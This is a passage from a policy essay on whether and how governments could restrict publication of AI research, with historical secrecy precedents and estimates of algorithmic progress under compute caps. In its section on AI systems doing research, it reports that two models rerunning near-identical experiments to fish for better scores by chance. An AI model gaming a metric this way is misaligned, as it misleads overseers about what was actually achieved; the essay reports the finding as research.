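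These measures mainly govern who receives money and whom they work with, and leave authors free to publish. Their supporters have evidence that openness carries more risk than Corson's panel found. The House Select Committee on China investigated Pentagon-funded research and counted about 1,400 papers from 2023 to 2025 that involved collaboration with Chinese institutions. More than 700 had partners connected to China's defence research and industry.

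The directive would give the university group in the example limited protection. If a federal grant had paid for the work, the funding agency could not suppress the unclassified result just because it found the paper alarming. If the university had used its own money, the directive would not apply. Either way, it would not protect the authors from a new criminal statute, and they would have to rely on the Constitution.

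## The case for secrecy without prosecuting authors, and its record

Under Directive 189, the US government can keep university research out of print only by classifying it. Some people who reject both a criminal ban and complete openness would build on classification. They think publishing a small number of results would do more harm than good, at least for a time, and would withhold them through official secrecy, agreement among researchers or delay. Authors who cooperate would commit no offence and, under most of these arrangements, could eventually publish.

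This avoids one of the hardest parts of a prosecution, because no court has to decide what a researcher foresaw unknown readers doing. An author who defies a classification order could still go to prison, since official secrecy needs a penalty for people who break it. But the author would know beforehand that the result was secret, and the offence would be revealing it, regardless of what any reader built.

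### What people propose for AI papers

Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, and MIRI's Scher described one legal design in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). Congress could let certain agencies classify AI research, including work by private researchers, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Researchers could publish once the government declassified their work, and anyone who published sooner would face consequences like those for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher call classification a sound policy, though they don't specifically endorse giving it priority, and they expect American courts to presume it unconstitutional. Classification would also be harsher than Directive 189, under which a funding agency decides whether research will be secret before it awards a grant. The university group in the example might finish its work without public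 money before an official declared the method secret.

Official review before publication would be a lighter version. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed it up, but concedes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how changes in the inputs to AI development affect what a model can do. Reviewers would therefore often have to guess whether a paper mattered.

Researchers could also delay publishing part of a result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a four-level "disclosure ladder" for safety research. At the delayed-release level, researchers immediately announce that a result exists and why they are holding back the details, then release the rest after a fixed time. If the university group did this, it might announce the two-thirds saving now and post the code in a year. The announcement alone would help its rivals, who would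 learn that such a saving was possible and could start looking for it.

The idea of delay comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes after a set period, often about 90 days, to give the maker time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this custom suits AI. They argued that this depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could find a remedy and spread it. Remedies are often harder to find for AI than for software, because no update can stop people being fooled by a fake video. There is no remedy at all for a cheaper training method, so delaying its publication could only give governments time to prepare.

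Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, considered the nuclear model of secrecy and rejected simple restrictions on publication as undesirable. It prefers norms that researchers help to write.

### A plan to slow AI by publishing more

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would make algorithmic research almost completely open. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said in Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", meaning the trained model's parameters. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he also urged companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models.

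The planners argue that a company gains little from racing to a discovery its competitors will see at once. Outside experts could also check a company's safety claims, and it would be harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model. The planners accept that published methods would reach secret projects. Their very rough guess is that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under their preferred arrangement, compared with about a seventh if researchers worked in sealed data centres. To limit the damage, the United States and China would agree to restrict the kinds of research companies did, but researchers would be free to publish the rest.

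*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises other parts of the plan but welcomes this one. Its author recalls that significant parts of the AI safety movement used to want knowledge of how AI works kept mostly secret. The author would be happy to see that end.

### The physicists' silence on fission

The best-known case of scientists agreeing to withhold findings began in early 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin reported that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was working in New York, asked colleagues not to publish measurements of those neutrons.

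In the spring of 1939, leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their fission research from publication, according to the US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945). Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, apparently because an American letter had gone to the journal *Physical Review* before everyone in the United States had joined. In April his team published an estimate of the number of neutrons released. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

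Publication then continued fairly freely for about a year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what appeared in American journals, and editors began sending it papers on fission. The historian Spencer Weart judges that the physicists' censorship took more than a year from the first attempt to become fairly complete. By then war had begun in Europe, and France was falling to Germany.

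The most valuable secret may have been a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. Mark and Scher cite a history of American classification by Arvin Quist, who wrote that German scientists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Other historians give the error less weight, because German officials also thought that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If Quist is right, secrecy worked here because it left an enemy's mistake uncorrected, and correcting mistakes is what defenders of openness want publication to do.

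Scientists who voluntarily withheld papers during the war had to wait for publication but kept credit for their work. On 5 March 1946 the editor of *Physical Review*, John Tate, forwarded a group of these papers, according to APS News (2024). The report of plutonium's discovery, written in early 1941, appeared in 1946 with a note giving the date the journal had received it.

The lack of published research also revealed that secret work was under way. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had so little open research to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, searched foreign journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. Without any secret source, he concluded that they were working on a bomb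 and wrote to Stalin. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to the website Scientific Russia. Soviet spies had reported on the British project in 1941, so his letter may have mattered less than the story suggests.

The episode has a serious weakness as a precedent for preventing superintelligence, because the secrecy slowed Germany's work while American work continued. Szilard and his colleagues wanted to stop Germany from building a bomb first, and most of them went on to help build one for the United States.

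### The cryptography review scheme

Until the 1970s, governments made and broke nearly all serious codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which later protected much of the internet's traffic.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as a private citizen, warning that cryptography papers at a forthcoming conference might break arms export rules. Hellman took legal advice and spoke at the conference in October, but he presented two students' results himself because the university's lawyer thought the students faced greater legal risk. The MIT group stopped mailing out its paper, which thousands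 of *Scientific American* readers had requested, and resumed in December. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written without orders from the agency. The letter delayed some copies of one paper by a few months, and the RSA method appeared in a journal in February 1978.

The government made a more formal attempt in April 1978, when the Patent Office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Davida faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June.

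The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then pressed for some control over publication, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group to find a compromise. In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and a committee would consider disagreements, but authors and journals could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the scheme, which faded as the field grew. There is little reason to think it kept any important method secret.

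British classification lasted longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, found a method essentially the same as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, two decades after the MIT version became public. Everyone at GCHQ had obeyed the rules, but outsiders who knew nothing of Cocks's work found the method themselves only about four years after he did.

### How secrecy orders work now

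Davida's order came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which still applies. According to USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent when the head of an interested agency believes that publishing the application would harm national security. Some orders mainly prevent unlawful exports and allow wide use of the technical data, others treat an invention as classified, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor can petition to disclose the invention or end the order, but the defence agency decides. USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order.

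Agencies had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In the previous twelve months they imposed 356 new orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. Only two of the new orders came from the NSA. Rehan (2026), in *Breaking Silence*, a book critical of the system, gives 6,543 orders for fiscal year 2025, using data from the Federation.

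Most secrecy orders seem to concern military technology, and many of the inventors work for the government or its contractors. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders on private inventors "a constitutionally suspect category" because they restrain the speech of private citizens. Agencies imposed 43 of these in fiscal year 2018. Rehan describes one on Budimir Damnjanović, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles. The order lasted from 2009 until 2015, although patent officials had agreed in 2011 that the invention deserved a patent. Damnjanović sued, partly on free-speech grounds, but settled confidentially in 2017 before any court decided the constitutional question.

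The Act covers only people who apply for patents. The university group in the example could avoid it by not applying for one, and once the group's code was online, an order would protect little.

### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately found mutations that helped viruses with H5 genes spread through the air between ferrets. Public-health officials could use a list of dangerous mutations to recognise a threatening strain in poultry, but somebody else might use it to make such a strain.

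That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the mutations or the detailed methods. The board could not enforce this. The following month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work and eventually extended it to about a year. Meanwhile, officials failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to those who needed them.

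In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports implied. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. The board's advice had delayed publication of the details by about half a year. According to the National Academies, Michael Imperiale, one of the board's original members, later said that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not heeded the board's first recommendation.

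Imperiale also described how the dispute led the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes journals, to create a committee that gives worrying papers extra review. It has asked authors to change their manuscripts but has not rejected any over safety or security.

The Dutch government used export controls instead. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send the paper to an American journal, under European rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. Those rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, but his institution, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, partly because it thought the research had too practical a goal to count as basic. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled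 that judgment without deciding whether a licence was required, because the centre already had one and had nothing left to gain. If the European Union put AI training methods on its control list, a Dutch university would face the same unanswered question about its papers.

### What AI laboratories withhold

The first thing an AI company withheld for safety was a model. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages over nine months. In August two computer-science graduates from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

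The companies now withhold methods too, mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI left the training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. It also withheld how it had trained o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through problems at length before answering, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. This secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several tests, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying the publication of papers it considered strategically important by six months.

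*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, gives evidence for Scher's point that such secrets are hard to keep. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways methods could leak or be stolen. Outsiders could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model from the product and copy it. Other methods can't be seen in the product but are short enough to pass on in conversation, and some experts thought the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The researchers take no position on which methods companies should keep secret.

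On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not name the affected algorithms. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

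No law is known to have forced the companies to keep quiet. Their secrecy gives defenders time to switch to the government's newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They gave no date for publishing the findings, but publication should become less dangerous as others finish switching.

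It is too early to judge whether the secrecy will hold. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Rivals can also infer from the announcement that there is something to find, as they could from the missing fission papers. Partial disclosure also has drawbacks, and conflicting warnings had unsettled markets during the preceding week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

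### Whether AI methods could stay secret

Secrecy lasted longest where few people could make the discovery. The carbon measurement required tons of very pure graphite and a team experienced with neutrons, and the only rival known to have tried it got it wrong. Public-key cryptography required little more than mathematicians and time, and GCHQ could not stop others from inventing it. Most AI methods are closer to cryptography in this respect. A university can use small models to develop a method like the one in the example paper, and thousands of groups around the world are trying to develop such methods.

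Scaling results for the largest models are more like the graphite measurement, because only a few companies and governments have enough chips to produce them. Secrecy could plausibly keep those results from everyone else for a while, but the companies best placed to build a superintelligence would still have them.

Agreement is also harder to get. The physicists failed to agree in 1939 because one laboratory in Paris refused, and succeeded in 1940, when most of those still able to publish were on the same side of a war or expected to be. Competition often leads AI companies to withhold research without any agreement, but it also leaves each company free to publish when that suits it, as DeepSeek did. Academics' careers depend on publishing, and a voluntary scheme in one country would not bind researchers in another.

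People find it easier to hold back a result when they know that the wait will end. The physicists could expect to publish after the war, and the flu researchers at first agreed to wait only 60 days. Agencies lifted more than 6,500 wartime secrecy orders on patents after 1945, according to an encyclopaedia article on the *Invention Secrecy Act*. By contrast, no treaty or event is expected to make powerful AI safe by a set date, and MIRI thinks the necessary research could take decades, so a young researcher who kept quiet for that long would give up a career.

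A fixed delay would restrict the university group less, but it might also achieve less. The group's method saves about as much as one ordinary year of progress, so if methods kept improving at that pace, the rest of the field would have found similar savings in other ways by the end of a one-year delay. The delay could still have some value, because the group's method might add to those savings.

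Keeping methods secret for longer would take far more than authors choosing not to publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could start on basic protections now, but keeping methods from the most capable foreign intelligence services could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might accept these measures with government help, but a university that adopted them could no longer operate as a university.

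## How far a published advance moves the field, and whether a ban would stop it

Withholding a paper or punishing its author slows AI down only if the field would have moved more slowly without that paper. Researchers have spent several years trying to measure how fast training methods improve, but they know much less about what any single paper adds.

### How fast methods improve

The figure people quote most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study led by the research group Epoch AI. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text and publication date. They started from the scaling rule that DeepMind published in 2022, in which a model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D:

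L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and training text, and that each effect grows by its own fixed percentage every year. They then estimated the percentages that best fitted the results. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the overall gain is the product of the two gains. They found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

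If the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also found that increased computation explained 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and better methods the rest.

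Several later estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling price of using open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price-based estimate as 3.22-fold a year, with a range of 1.54 to 6.75, on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

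But the agreement may be partly luck. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of the published estimates, gives error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Few developers disclose how much computation they use, and the 2024 study treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, which is untrue. One critic calculated that correcting this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower. The review's best guess is faster, about tenfold a year, because it includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The 80 per cent range is 2-fold to 50-fold.

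### What happens to a fixed cap

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If that ceiling stayed fixed while better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the compute needed would fall 64-fold in four years. A legal run would then do what took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods available when the ban began. After about four years and five months, a legal run would match a 10^26 FLOP run that used those original methods. The largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

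To keep the ceiling equally strict after four years, a regulator would have to lower it to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI would let anyone keep without monitoring could do that much computation in eleven days.

The result depends heavily on the rate, because any error in it compounds.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after four years |
|---|---|---|
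| Ho and colleagues, slow end (halving in 14.3 months) | 1.8-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end (halving in 4.5 months) | 6.3-fold | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP |

MIRI has also published a much higher figure, sixtyfold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That figure measures how quickly later developers match a level of ability that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is attainable, and some train their models on a stronger model's output. If a ban prevented superintelligence, developers would have no such model to catch up with. The sixtyfold figure may be a fair guide to how soon small groups could match the leading models of 2026, which would be worrying if those models are already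 dangerous.

### What one paper adds

The example paper's threefold saving equals about 1.6 halvings, or 12.7 months of progress at the trend of one halving every eight months. If the saving holds in a run of 10^24 FLOP and nobody else would ever have found the method, every later level of ability arrives 12.7 months sooner under the cap.

Suppose that another group would have published the same method six months later. Developers would have it from the sixth month even if the first group hadn't published. The paper then brings forward only the levels that legal runs reach during those six months, and by six months at most. Levels due in the third or fourth year arrive on the same date with or without the paper. The paper could matter for longer if other researchers built on it, since their work might also start up to six months early.

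No one can observe what would have happened if a paper had not been published. Ho and colleagues caution that their method cannot give reliable figures for particular innovations, though they separately estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold (range 3.3 to 45.7).

A general ban would have more effect than suppressing one paper, because it would also stop the group that would have published in the sixth month. The example paper may therefore matter little alone, even if thousands of such papers together produce much of the trend. This is a better argument for restricting a whole field than for giving one author a long prison sentence.

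### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations all assume that a method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold saving. The savings also overlapped, so all the improvements they tested, including the move to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a combined saving of 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold.

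Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated a 352-fold advantage. Correcting the 2020 scaling rule added another 3.7-fold gain. Measured in halvings of the computation needed, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress they could explain.

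If they are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries is two discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. A cap would then slow progress far more than the table suggests. As a rough illustration, if 88 per cent of the trend depends on growing computation, four years under a fixed cap would bring about 0.7 halvings instead of six. A legal run would achieve what took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods, hardly more than on the first day.

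*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is the model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. When A is larger than T, a better algorithm doesn't make the model more capable until developers can train with more computation.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions are extrapolated to 10^23. MIRI's ceiling is also about 77 times higher than the budget at which the transformer's estimated advantage was 352-fold, so a legal run would be more than large enough to demonstrate another invention on that scale.

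The university group tested its method only on small models, so it cannot know whether the saving will shrink or grow in larger ones. If it shrinks, as Ho and colleagues expect some methods' savings to do, the paper would help a hospital more than a leading AI company. But the saving may grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of a method worth a twofold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold gain at 10^25. If the gain appeared only above 10^24 FLOP, law-abiding developers could not use it, and the paper would help only people who broke the cap or worked in countries without one. An official deciding whether to ban the paper would have the same small-scale results as the university group, and could not tell which of these cases applied.

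### The computation needed to find a method

To estimate how much computation researchers need to discover a method, Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 published innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the computation in the experiments that introduced them (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). The transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 25,000 times less than MIRI's ceiling. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same calculation faster and their inventors could check the result without training a model.

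Barnett then found that even a strict cap, limiting researchers to the computation that trained GPT-2 or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically and should probably be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

This is MIRI's best evidence that limits on chips need limits on research as well. Barnett acknowledges that the totals leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that a method holds up in large models. But researchers who were short of chips would probably have managed with less computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

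Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues can both be true. A small group can invent a method with little compute, but nobody learns how much it helps until a developer with a large cluster tries it. A cap on compute would prevent many of those trials but not the inventions, so untested methods might accumulate for anyone who later ignored the cap.

### How much progress appears in papers

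Nobody has measured what share of frontier progress appears in papers. Barnett's list covers only open models, whose developers explained how they built them, and omits whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. Anthropic, at least, evidently keeps some useful information secret. It gave the evaluators internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

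Some progress may come from work that would not appear in a paper. Epoch AI suspects that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the gains. Developers now filter web text heavily, write synthetic text for particular skills and pay other companies to prepare training material. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A ban on publishing would leave these datasets with the companies that own them.

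If leading companies keep more of their methods secret, smaller developers could fall further behind. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers will still eventually reach any given level of capability, as long as shared progress does not stop completely. If so, a ban that stopped only half the papers would delay the danger but not remove it.

### How quickly others find a secret method

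The clearest recent case is OpenAI's o1. The company kept its training method secret, but DeepSeek matched the model about four months later. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models like o1 was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computation used for basic training. At the trend rate of a doubling every eight months, a gain that large takes about 27 months, and OpenAI's secrecy protected it for about four.

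DeepSeek did have help, because its researchers could see from the product that the approach worked. A method that only makes training cheaper gives outsiders fewer clues. Rediscovery can also take years, as it did when outsiders reinvented GCHQ's secret cipher.

Known cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders hear of a secret method when someone leaks or rediscovers it. If a company has quietly used a training trick for three years and nobody else has found it, the record doesn't include it. The six months in the calculation above is plausible for a popular line of research, but the true figure could be far longer for an unusual idea.

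### AI systems that do the research

The six-month estimate could also become too long if AI systems start finding methods themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this on two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They gave each one 3,000 hours of chip time (16 chips for about eight days), cut it off from the internet and told it to invent a better way to train a model after its basic training. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

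Apparently by reusing older techniques, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still fell short of its result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. At least for today's AI systems, a published paper leaves a good deal of work to do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly finds, from two case studies, that agents do well mainly on tasks where success is easy to check.

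AI systems working alongside people already make a large difference to the pace of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based on 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the figure could be as low as 1.1 times or as high as 2.9, depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed the point that its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.

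These findings fit together if AI speeds up coding and testing while people still supply most of the ideas. The same division of labour seems to appear in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, human researchers developed Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that cut the training time by 21 per cent. Contestants credited AI systems with helping on four recent entries.

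If AI assistance doubled the speed at which methods improve, the compute needed for training would halve twelve times in four years, and a legal run would be equivalent to 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This is only an illustration, because METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast the compute needed for training falls. But the acceleration it found is inside a company, and much of it can't be seen from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by the models Anthropic had released, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. A ban on publishing would not slow this work, and a ban on the research itself would have to apply inside the companies.

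### Capability research and safety research

Most people who want to restrict capability-enhancing research would like safety research to continue. Learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate the two. People choose the better of two answers, many times over. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the main model until its answers score well.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula, a central problem in AI safety. Using about 900 comparisons from one person, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip.

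Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The trained models also made things up less often. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose release that November brought enormous investment into the industry.

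So the same technique made models better behaved and much more useful. Barnett mentions it as an example of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues list a close relative, Anthropic's constitutional AI, among the methods that make a model more useful without making its basic training more efficient. In constitutional AI, a model learns partly by judging its own answers against written principles. A law that banned only research that saves computation would miss both techniques, but one that banned anything that makes a leading model more capable, as MIRI's first draft would, might well cover them.

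An official who read "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" when it appeared in 2017 would have seen a safety project that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and would have had little reason to stop it. By 2022 its importance was obvious, but the method had been public for five years.

Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that avoiding the method would at best have created an "overhang", in which people underestimate what AI can do for longer and progress later comes more abruptly. Like the other arguments about rediscovery, this one depends on when another group would have done the work, which nobody can check.

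Some research is less ambiguous. The example paper is about making training cheaper, while a test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon adds little to the model's abilities. Legislators could ban only research that clearly advances capabilities. But such a ban would have allowed research on training with human feedback, which probably did more to speed up the industry than most papers on efficiency.

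### A ban in one country or in several

Suppose, in a ban's favour, that published papers produce the whole eight-month trend and that nobody replaces the ones it stops. If a country responsible for 5 per cent of the progress banned publication, the halving time would rise to about 8.4 months. The six halvings, which now take four years, would take about two and a half months longer. A ban in a country responsible for half the progress would double the four years to eight, and a ban across a coalition responsible for 80 per cent would extend them to 20.

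These shares are invented, but they illustrate why a British ban alone would achieve almost nothing and why MIRI wants the United States and China in the same agreement. The real delays would be shorter because researchers outside the coalition would find some of the missing methods themselves. Barnett thinks America's rivals probably already have enough chips for that work. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, although Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Companies inside the coalition would also keep improving their methods in private unless the ban covered research as well as papers.

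A delay could still be useful to governments that expect limits on chips to stop working, which *The Closing Window* warns could eventually happen. A twenty-year delay would give them time to find another way to control AI, but two and a half months would be too short.

No coalition could withdraw what its members had already published. The transformer, the corrected scaling rule and DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 are on servers all over the world. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gains from the transformer and the corrected rule grow with scale, anyone with enough chips could keep benefiting from both without any new papers.

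## Whether publishing a paper fits the crime of preparation

A paper can bring powerful AI closer without making its authors criminals, because a prosecutor usually has to prove what a defendant intended. Suppose Parliament or Congress made it a crime to build a superintelligence but passed no special rule about research. The university group publishes the example paper, and a year later a company it has never heard of uses the method in an illegal project. Whether the group was guilty would depend on the general law about attempts and helping other people commit crimes.

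### Attempt

Many American states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 5.01, a person commits an attempt by purposely taking a substantial step in a course of conduct "planned to culminate in his commission of the crime". The step must also strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 likewise requires intent to commit the offence.

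The university group does not plan to build a superintelligence and could not afford the chips. Its paper looks like thousands of others, so publishing it does not corroborate an intent to build one. A prosecutor could not rely on recklessness either, because someone who carelessly risks a result has not tried to bring it about.

Suppose an author secretly wants a superintelligence and publishes in the hope that some company will build one. Under section 5.01(3) of the Model Penal Code, conduct designed to help another person commit a crime can be an attempt even if the other person never tries. The English Act excludes attempts to aid, but this author would probably be guilty of a different English offence. In either country, the prosecutor would need private messages or similar evidence of that intent, because the paper itself would read exactly like an innocent one.

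### Helping somebody else

An accomplice in England must intend to help and must know the facts that make the act criminal. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that foreseeing another person's crime is only evidence of intent to help with it. American federal law also requires an intent to help the crime succeed. The university group had no such intent and knew nothing of the company's plans.

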